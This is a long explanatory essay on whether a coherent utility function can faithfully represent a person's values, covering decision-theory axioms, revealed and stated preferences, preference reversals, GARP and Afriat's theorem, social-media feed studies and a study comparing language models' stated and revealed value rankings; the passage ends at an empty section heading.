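# Whether a coherent utility function can faithfully represent someone's values

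## Utility functions, coherence and what a faithful representation would be

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, and philosophers use them to study rational choice. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many artificial intelligence researchers use them to specify the human values that a machine should serve. If one function could represent everything a person values, others could use it to advise that person, decide on their behalf and predict what they will do next.

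Suppose that a woman, Anna, says she values generosity. Every December her office collects for a food bank, and she puts in $20. When she thinks it over calmly, with her bank statement in front of her, she regrets giving so little, though she also concludes that $500 would leave her short for the rent. Take just three possible gifts, and suppose that whenever she actually picks between two of them she picks the smaller. Three sets of numbers then have some claim to be her utility function:

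| Gift | What she does | What she says | What she thinks on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $500 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each column is consistent, but each has a different gift at the top. The economist John Harsanyi, cited in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016), treated people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction as two indicators of the utility they attach to a situation. Anna's case needs finer distinctions. Her donations show her revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices that have consequences. What she tells people about generosity gives her stated preferences, which she reports without having to live with the result. Her regret is part of her considered judgement, which is what she accepts after reflecting on the relevant facts and arguments. The mathematics of utility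 can't determine which of these to use, because it starts from a ranking that somebody has already chosen to trust.

### Preferences and the first two axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another instead of calling either good. For example, Anna may value generosity and prefer giving $100 to giving $20. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct such preferences from their values and reasons. A utility function therefore records values indirectly, through the comparisons they lead to.

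A utility function need not represent pleasure or self-interest. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, which they used to explain preferences. In the early twentieth century, they began to start with preferences and choose numbers to match them. A person who ranks the welfare of strangers above her own comfort can therefore have a utility function.

Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the consistency conditions, or axioms, under which some utility function fits them all. Below, "weakly prefers" means "likes at least as much".

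Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose Anna is comparing a charity that would teach two more people to read with one that would let two more people reach the age of sixty. If she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good, her preferences violate completeness.

Transitivity is the axiom that anyone who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. If someone likes the food bank at least as much as the library, and the library at least as much as the opera, she must like the food bank at least as much as the opera.

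According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function that represents someone's preferences over a finite set of options exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that every pair of options can be compared, and transitivity rules out cycles, so the options can be ranked, with ties allowed, and each rank given a number. The numbers represent only the order, so Anna's reflective scores of 1, 2 and 3 could equally be 1, 2 and 900. Theorists call such a function ordinal for this reason.

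### Gambles and expected utility

A ranking of options is not enough to rank gambles over them. Suppose four options are numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, with higher numbers for preferred options. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Numbering the top option 10 instead of 5 would keep the same order, but the second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

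In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on an idea of Frank Ramsey's to get more than a ranking from someone's preferences. They used preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. This places Bangkok three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whereas a ranking would only place it somewhere between them.

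That calculation assumes people value a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with two further axioms about preferences.

Continuity is the axiom that if B lies between A and C in someone's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. It implies that the person would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in return for a small gain. For example, people do cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a minute risk of death.

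Independence is the axiom that a preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Precisely, for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above zero, a person weakly prefers L to M exactly when she weakly prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N". A strict preference therefore stays strict. If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

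The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. (It treats such a compound lottery as the simple one with the same final probabilities.) A person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that she weakly prefers L to M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least as great as that of M. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

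EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities under L. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a positive. So the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but comparisons between differences in utility are not. Real evidence determines much less, because the theorem assumes that the person has a preference between every pair of lotteries, and nobody can ask about them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite collection of options. Economists who work with finite data use other conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a utility function to fit the data. One is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), an exact test of whether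 a utility function can account for choices made within a budget.

### What "represent" means

In both theorems, "represent" has a narrow sense. For lotteries, Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that the function represents a person in the sense that she weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if the function gives it at least as high an expected utility. If we also assume that people choose what they prefer, then she chooses as if she were maximizing the function, but this does not imply that she calculates anything.

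Economists have used "as if" explanations since at least 1948, when Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They added that it made no difference whether people said they did so, or whether psychologists could find any evidence of it. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) illustrates this by comparing two versions of expected utility theory. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, from 1738, the decision maker works out the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the products for each lottery and chooses the lottery with the highest total. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, she ranks the lotteries and chooses the top one. She doesn't use a utility function to decide, but a theorist can derive one from her ranking afterwards.

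### A summary of choices, or something behind them

Does a function derived in this way describe anything about Anna apart from her choices? Dietrich and List call the two main answers behaviourism and mentalism. For a behaviourist, preferences and utilities just re-describe what people do. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended a "mindless economics" in 2008, hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view only the first column of Anna's table has any standing. (Completeness also comes free, on the assumption that a person who has to choose always does choose something.)

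Mentalists hold that preferences and utilities are real mental states, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. Dietrich and List take this side. They argue that what counts as evidence in a science can change, so economists have no principled reason to exclude what people say. They also argue that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. In their example, Franz leaves his office for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. If he had believed the office had coffee, the same preference would have led to a different choice, which is a problem for anyone who equates preference with choice.

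The two views differ most over explanation and advice. If utility is by definition whatever Anna's choices maximize, then "she gave $20 because that had the highest utility" explains nothing. The reviewer of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this complaint and adds that such a function supports the advice to keep one's preferences consistent but offers too little guidance in situations one has never faced. An adviser who justifies a recommendation by Anna's utility function needs the function to reflect something she cares about, and a consistent record of her past choices may not do that.

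Some positions fall in between. Buchak separates two questions that writers often conflate: whether preferences define the utility function or only help us discover it, and whether the function corresponds to anything psychologically real. Functionalists, for instance, hold that utility is real even though its role in preference at least partly constitutes it. Moscati would keep the psychological vocabulary because it is useful for explanation, without committing to the existence of the things it names. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right reading depends on the purpose, with the mentalist reading better for describing people and the behaviourist one required for normative uses of the theory.

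What counts as a faithful representation depends heavily on whether one is a behaviourist or a mentalist. A strict behaviourist need only ask whether the function matches Anna's choices, past and future, while a mentalist can accept that it matches all of them and still think it misrepresents her.

### Three tests, and a question they leave open

*Fit*, the easiest test to pass, is whether the function reproduces the answers it was built from. Every column of Anna's table fits its own evidence perfectly, and the ordinal theorem guarantees a perfect fit for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list. A theorist can also achieve fit by describing the options more finely. If "an apple on a Monday" and "an apple on a Tuesday" count as different things, hardly any pattern of choices is inconsistent, but no option ever comes up twice, so the function gives no information about the next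 choice.

*Prediction* tests whether the function gets new choices right, including held-out choices, which the researcher doesn't use when fitting the function. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may like apples better or, as Schwarz suggests in *Objects of revealed preference*, may want to leave the banana for somebody else. A function that scores apples above bananas fits the choice either way, but it fails if the person later eats alone and takes the banana. Economists usually assume that people care only about bundles of goods, and Schwarz thinks their functions often misrepresent people's values for this reason. Anna's numbers have the same weakness because they are assigned to sums of money. If she gives $20 because her colleagues can see the list, she may give a very different amount to an anonymous collection.

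*Endorsement* tests whether the person accepts what the function recommends. Her first reaction may be a poor guide, and philosophers often appeal to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoting Richard Arneson, calls "ideally considered" preferences: those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. These are hard to work out from the preferences she has now. For much the same reason, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post for AI safety researchers, separates two hypotheses, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a utility function is a useful model of what people prefer. The other is that a given person's values would converge on some utility function with enough time for reflection.

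None of Anna's three columns both matches her current behaviour and has her endorsement. The function built from her donations fits them and will probably predict next December's gift, but she would be dismayed to see an adviser act on it. The function built from what she says she values predicts badly and ranks first a gift she rejects when she thinks about her rent. She endorses her reflective ranking, but it mispredicts her behaviour unless she changes her ways.

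Suppose she has a colleague who gives nothing, says that charity is for fools, and on long and well-informed reflection is content with that. One function could pass all three tests for him, but his coherence would not settle a fourth question, whether his values are any good. Buchak compares the axioms to logic, which can show that someone's beliefs are consistent without showing that they are reasonable given the evidence. Likewise, perfectly consistent preferences may or may not be reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Andrews points out that a language model that satisfied every axiom would act on some well-defined set of beliefs and some well-defined utility function, both of which could be terrible.

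## Choosing the evidence: what people do, what they say and what they think on reflection

To build a utility function for Anna, someone first has to collect her comparisons between options. Some could come from her bank statements and others from a questionnaire, though a long conversation about what she owes to strangers might contradict both. Economists have argued over purchases and questionnaires for most of a century and know a good deal about how each can mislead, but they know much less about how such a conversation can.

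### Deeds

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists build the theory of demand on purchases alone, without speculating about buyers' minds. In this theory of revealed preference, a shopper who takes x when she could have had y reveals a preference for x, so her utility function assigns x a higher number than y.

Choices are useful evidence because a person has a motive to get them right when they have consequences for her. She doesn't need to understand herself or be candid with a researcher. Many people also trust deeds over words because deeds expose hypocrisy. To predict what Anna will put in the December collection, it would be hard to find better evidence than what she gave in the last ten Decembers.

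The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that the programme's results follow too easily from its definitions, under which anyone who is consistent appears to maximize their own utility, even a "raving altruist". He accepted Samuelson's answer that the theory still has content, because people could turn out to be inconsistent. But inconsistency is hard to test for. If a man buys fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday, his receipts don't show whether he is inconsistent, likes variety or has stopped liking fish.

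Sen's larger complaint was that the approach ignores every source of information about preference and welfare except choice, and infers too much from choice. A choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

Sen uses "commitment" to mean acting for a reason other than one's own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, distinguishes it from sympathy, in which other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Someone who feels sick when she learns that others are being tortured feels sympathy, and if she helps them in order to feel better, her action is in a sense egoistic. Sen first defined a committed act as one that a person believes will leave her worse off than another available act. He then widened the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the person, provided that this is not why she does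 them. The test is whether she would have done the same thing if she had expected another act to be better for her.

Suppose two of Anna's colleagues, Ben and Clara, each give the food bank $100. Ben enjoys thinking about the meals it will buy. Clara gets no pleasure from giving but believes that people on good salaries owe it. Their bank statements are identical, so a strict behaviourist would derive the same utility function for both. Yet if the food bank stopped sending its cheerful newsletter, Ben might stop giving and Clara would not. Clara's function also doesn't measure what is good for her. Sen calls choices like hers counter-preferential, because they break the assumption that the chosen option must be at least as good for the chooser as the alternatives.

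Norms cause a similar problem. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses cases like that of a polite guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but takes nothing when it holds one. An observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" will conclude that she both prefers an apple to nothing and prefers nothing to an apple.

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen in rejecting revealed preference theory, but would keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that determine it. In this sense, Clara prefers to give, all things considered, and the guest prefers leaving the last apple to taking it. This notion suits a utility function well, since the function's numbers need not represent welfare. But it helps only an observer who knows why Clara gives and how many apples were in the bowl, and a list of choices doesn't include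 either fact.

### Words

People care about many things they never get to buy, such as the survival of a species, and a researcher who wants to know how much that matters to Anna has to ask her. Asking is also cheap, and the researcher can choose a question that distinguishes Ben from Clara. The drawback is that respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers.

Economists usually ask people for their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to get something. Imagined payments are typically higher than real ones, a difference known as hypothetical bias. Estimates of its size vary a lot. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, and Ohio State University announced their main finding under the title *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also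 finds a factor of two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* finds an average factor of 3.2 across 159 comparisons from 50 papers. For consumer goods, however, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds an average bias of only 21%. Part of the spread probably comes from a few enormous overstatements, which pull averages up.

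If Anna doubled every figure, her ranking of charities would stay the same, and only her trade-offs between charity and the money she keeps would be wrong. But in the consumer-goods analysis, the exaggeration was greater for expensive products and for specialty goods, so a ranking built from such answers would put some of these too high. People may also misreport what they look for in an option. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in health research, cites a comparison by Mark and Swait (2004) of how doctors choose treatments for alcohol problems. The estimated weight on a drug's efficacy was 0.46 in the doctors' stated preferences and 0.22 in their actual prescribing.

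One remedy is "cheap talk", a script warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. In a survey about faster-acting treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, also in Catalog of Bias, people who got the warning offered $35 on average, compared with $255 among those who didn't. That is a sevenfold difference, while people usually exaggerate by closer to twofold. The warning may have corrected the bias or overcorrected it, and only data on real payments could show which.

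Stated amounts can also be insensitive to scale. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Taken literally, the extra 198,000 birds are worth $8. Respondents may have pictured a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the distress this caused them, or they may just have been saying that they care about birds. Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in 1997 and found that most did detect higher payments for larger quantities. But a payment can rise with the number of birds and still rise far too little to reflect what the respondent would think each bird was worth.

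### Considered judgement

When Anna regrets the $20 gift, she has already considered what she did, what she says about generosity and what she owes in rent, and has decided what to stand by. This is the main reason to think that considered judgement is closest to a person's values. She may have given out of habit or to look good in front of colleagues, and her answer to a survey may depend on how the question was worded. When she reflects, she can notice and discount such influences.

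Considered judgement can be wrong about a person's values. Huckleberry Finn concludes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't do it. Most readers think that Huck's values show in what he does, and that his reasoning merely repeats what his neighbours taught him. One could reply that Huck's judgement isn't considered, because he has never heard a decent argument against slavery. But that reply makes considered judgement harder to find, since nobody has heard every argument that bears on their values.

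A researcher also can't directly observe what Anna thinks on reflection. The researcher has only Anna's report, which is another stated preference and can go wrong in the same ways. Anna may reach a different view if she hears the arguments in another order or from somebody she wants to impress. Reflection also takes time, so a researcher can collect only a few considered judgements from a person who makes thousands of choices.

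Research on news and social media gives some idea of what people say when they stop to think. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants distinguished clearly between posts that draw more engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They considered the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, and traded trustworthiness off against relevance. This makes it hard to score posts one at a time, because a post's value depends on what else is in the feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that ranks posts by the weights users set on their own values, so users are more or less writing their own utility functions. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially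 from feeds ranked by engagement.

### Twitter's feed: a case where the sources disagree

In 2023 Twitter, now X, ordered its main feed by predicting which tweets each user would reply to, retweet or linger over. This ranking treats engagement as revealed preference, on the assumption that users want to see whatever they react to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption against what users said they wanted.

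Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed both sets in random order and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological set makes a good baseline because following an account is a deliberate choice. If the algorithm's tweets are angrier than the baseline, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference.

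Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The differences in ratings are small and don't show that people hate their feeds, but they suggest that, by users' own account, using behavioural data to choose tweets improved their feeds very little overall and made them worse for politics.

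Engagement can badly mislead an observer about what people value. In a field experiment described in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), users who saw less toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. An observer who judged only by time spent would conclude that these users wanted the toxic content.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) started from general values instead of individual posts. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), they surveyed 715 users on a standard list of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People tend to engage more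 with content they disagree with, and the algorithm responds to engagement, even an angry reply, by showing them more of that content.

Ranking by what users say they want has a drawback, because it may reduce hostility mainly by hiding attacks on the user's own side. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by taking the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level.

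The pool of twenty tweets may partly explain this. About half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side, which users might have welcomed. When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and did not become more one-sided. But that rule added the researchers' own value to what the users had asked for. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which the researchers discuss, found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. In politics, favouring one's own side may be deliberate, in which case asking people to think before they answer won't remove it.

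### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

So far, each kind of evidence has looked like a reading, good or bad, of preferences that already exist. Experiments on gambling put that in doubt. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one, in which the prizes are points that convert into money:

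| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36, to win 400 | 1/36, to lose 100 | 386 |
| Long shot | 11/36, to win 1,600 | 25/36, to lose 150 | 385 |

One student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times the experimenters offered him the pair. They also asked him, for each bet separately, the lowest price at which he would sell it. He asked 400 points for the safe bet and, in the end, 550 for the long shot.

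No utility function can fit both sets of answers. If his price for a bet is the sum he finds exactly as good as playing it, then the long shot is as good as 550 points and the safe bet is as good as 400. He prefers 550 points to 400, so by transitivity he prefers the long shot, but he chose the safe bet.

Many other people reversed as he did. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing bets of this sort, and 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet of a pair. Reversals in the opposite direction were rare. The main pattern was weaker when the experimenters asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, but it persisted with real payouts. Of 14 students who gambled for money after careful instruction, six always reversed and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found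 the same thing among the customers of a Las Vegas casino.

Carelessness doesn't explain why people's choices conflict with their prices. Suppose a proportion p of people's true preferences favour the safe bet, and people make random slips at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. We can then calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of choice and price occurs. Lichtenstein and Slovic got 0.295 for the first experiment. But the maximum of p(1 − p) is 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data.

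Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The size of the possible losses affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets, while the size of the possible winnings affected the prices but not the choices. Both ways of collecting preferences led people to neglect something, so it would be premature to discard the prices and treat the choices as the real preferences.

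Reflection does not always settle which of a person's conflicting answers to trust. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the students who had gambled for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so when they saw how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. One of those two was the student with the 550-point price, and a transcript of his interview with Lichtenstein and Slovic survives. Lichtenstein supposed that he bought the long shot from her for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and sold that back to her for 401. He would then have no bet, as at the start, and 149 fewer points. He laughed and agreed that his answers didn't fit together. But he would not cut his price for the long shot to 399, because it was worth more than that to him, and he would not say that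 he'd be happier playing it. On reflection, he could see that his answers conflicted but not which one to change. It is also hard to know how many of the nine who did change had discovered what they really wanted, since some may have just wanted the interview to end.

### Letting the respondent say "it depends"

Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects always had to name a bet or a price. An experiment on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, shows how much can hang on whether respondents may decline. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models two tasks involving 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get a stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values should take priority, for every pair. To get a revealed ranking, they gave it up to 3,000 dilemmas in which the two possible actions served different values, and counted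 which values won. (The dilemmas were imaginary, so "revealed" has a weaker sense here than it has for economists: nothing happened as a result of the choices.)

They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The outcome depended on where the models could answer "equal" or "depends":

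| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | May say "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

This Llama model's stated values appear to largely match its behaviour in the middle row but not in the top row. The difference comes from the set of permitted answers and the researchers' decision to leave "equal" and "depends" out of the rankings. When those answers were allowed, the models gave them to at least 48% of the stated questions, and some gave them to nearly all. In the middle row, leaving them out removes the comparisons on which a model had no firm view, and the remaining preferences match its behaviour better. When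 the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, which left too few choices to rank 16 values reliably. The low correlations in the bottom row are therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values. A likelier explanation, which Mahajan and colleagues favour, is that many models have no clear overall ranking of these values in concrete situations.

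They also tried to close the gap by instructing each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas, but this often made the agreement worse.

### Rules for collecting the evidence

Before collecting evidence, a researcher should say which source the function is meant to represent. Anna's past gifts are the natural choice for predicting her next one. For advising her, her considered judgement matters most, though her past gifts will show which advice she is likely to ignore. For things that nobody sells, what people say may be the only evidence. Pooling the sources doesn't remove the need to choose between them. Averaging the three columns of Anna's table puts the $100 gift on top, but the numbers in each column show only the order of the gifts. Writing 9 instead of 3 for the $20 gift in the column for what she does would leave that column's order unchanged, yet give the $20 gift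 the highest average.

It also helps to use more than one procedure on the same options. If Lichtenstein and Slovic had asked only for choices, or only for prices, their data would have looked tidy and they would not have noticed that the two can conflict. Where Anna's choices, prices and ratings agree, the comparison is probably firm. Where they disagree, the researcher should keep the conflicting answers and report the conflict, because picking the more convenient answer would mean deciding for her. In a survey about money, it is worth making a few of the payments real to find out how much this group exaggerates about these goods.

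Finally, researchers should let respondents say they prefer neither option, and should record "equal" and "it depends" as separate answers, because they mean different things for a utility function. If Anna finds two gifts equally good, they get the same number. If she says it depends, the researcher should ask what it depends on. She may say she'd give $100 if she had already paid the rent and $20 if she hadn't, in which case she can rank the options once their descriptions include whether the rent is paid. If she finds nothing that would settle it, her preferences are incomplete, and a function that gives those two gifts numbers anyway will contain a preference she doesn't have.

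## Testing the answers for consistency

After recording Anna's answers, a researcher checks whether any utility function could fit them all. If Anna has ranked a short list of charities, the researcher only needs to look for cycles. But most real choices aren't rankings. Someone spending money picks one combination out of thousands, and her income and the prices differ from one occasion to the next. Economists have an exact test for such choices, and a stricter one for choices between gambles.

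### Two budgets that contradict each other

Suppose an experimenter gives Anna $60 to divide between herself and a stranger. She keeps $10 and gives the stranger $50. In a second round she has $40, but the experimenter doubles whatever she gives. She keeps $30 and gives $10, so the stranger gets $20.

| Division | Cost in round 1 | Cost in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for Anna, $50 for the stranger | $60 (her choice) | $35 |
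| $30 for Anna, $20 for the stranger | $50 | $40 (her choice) |

In round 1 she chose the 10/50 division when she could have had 30/20 with $10 left over. In round 2 she chose 30/20 when she could have had 10/50 with $5 left over. A utility function that fitted both choices would have to give each division a higher number than the other.

This argument depends on the $10 left over in round 1. Without it, Anna might find the two divisions equally good and pick a different one each time. With it, she could have improved on 30/20, so she must like 10/50 strictly better. This assumes that, for any division, she would welcome some small change, which economists call non-satiation. Some assumption like this is necessary because a function that gives every option the same number fits any choices. The test doesn't require generosity, so a person who kept every dollar in both rounds would pass.

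The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of rounds. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to any bundle that cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to any that cost less. GARP forbids cycles that contain a strict preference, so if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, the last bundle must not be strictly revealed preferred to the first. Anna's chain has two links, but chains can be much longer when there are more rounds.

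### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a non-satiated utility function will satisfy GARP, since otherwise some bundle would have a higher utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the more surprising converse, that if a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all. So if the choices pass GARP, no other test on the same data can reject utility maximization.

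The theorem works by looking for two numbers for each round. One, u, is the utility of what the person chose. The other, λ, is positive and stands for how much utility an extra dollar would have been worth in that round. For any two rounds s and t, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of the round-s choice at round-t prices − money spent in round t)

So if Anna could have bought the other bundle for less, it must be worse than what she chose. If it was too expensive, it may be better, but by no more than the extra money would have been worth to her. Her two rounds give

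u₂ ≤ u₁ − 10λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ − 5λ₂

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −10λ₁ − 5λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose that in round 2 she had kept $10 and the stranger had received $60. That division costs $70 at round-1 prices, so the first condition becomes u₂ ≤ u₁ + 10λ₁. All the conditions hold if u₁ = 0, u₂ = 5 and both λs are 1. A computer can find such numbers quickly for any number of rounds, or show that none exist.

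The numbers also supply a utility function. For any division, work out the right-hand side of the condition for each round and take the smallest result. If Anna gets a dollars and the stranger gets b, this gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + b − 60 and a + b/2 − 35

Her round-1 choice scores 0 and her new round-2 choice scores 5, and nothing else she could have afforded in either round scores higher. (Many other functions fit these two choices just as well.)

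### How far from consistent

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a person can fail it through one careless click in fifty rounds. In 1973 Afriat proposed a score for near misses, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The researcher shrinks every budget by the same proportion and counts a bundle as rejected only if the person could still have afforded it with the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the original budgets that leaves no contradictions.

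In round 1, the division Anna rejected cost 50/60 of her budget, or about 0.833. In round 2, the division she rejected cost 35/40, or 0.875. If both budgets shrink to just under 87.5% of their original size, she can no longer afford the rejected division in round 2, and the contradiction disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 0.875.

Economists usually interpret the shortfall from 1 as waste. If Anna prefers 10/50, then in round 2 she spent $40 on something worse than she could have had for $35, wasting $5, or 12.5% of her budget. If she prefers 30/20, she wasted $10 out of $60 in round 1, or nearly 17%. The index is based on the smaller percentage. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends an interpretation along these lines, in which the person has a definite utility function but spends more than she needs to reach a given level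 of utility. The smaller waste doesn't show that Anna prefers 10/50, and she might reject that reading.

Critics doubt that the score measures irrationality. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the waste interpretation and argues that the index can conflict with other plausible measures. One person can have less stable preferences than another and get a better score. This is partly because the index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. Someone who contradicts herself once in fifty rounds, as Anna did, can get the same 0.875 as someone who does so twenty times.

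Andrews points out that the index can also miss a contradiction. Suppose Anna had only $35 in round 2, kept $25 and gave up $10, so that the stranger got $20. She still violates GARP, because that division would have cost only $45 in round 1. But 10/50 now costs her whole round-2 budget, so shrinking the budget at all makes it unaffordable, and her CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random and people spend their whole budgets. Another remedy is to measure how much money a trader could extract from the person's contradictions, as Lichtenstein did with the student and his two bets. That amount is positive whenever GARP fails, although it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. The difference between a CCEI of 0.99 and one of 0.80 probably means something, but given these problems, I would not conclude much from the difference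 between 0.95 and 0.93.

### How consistent people are

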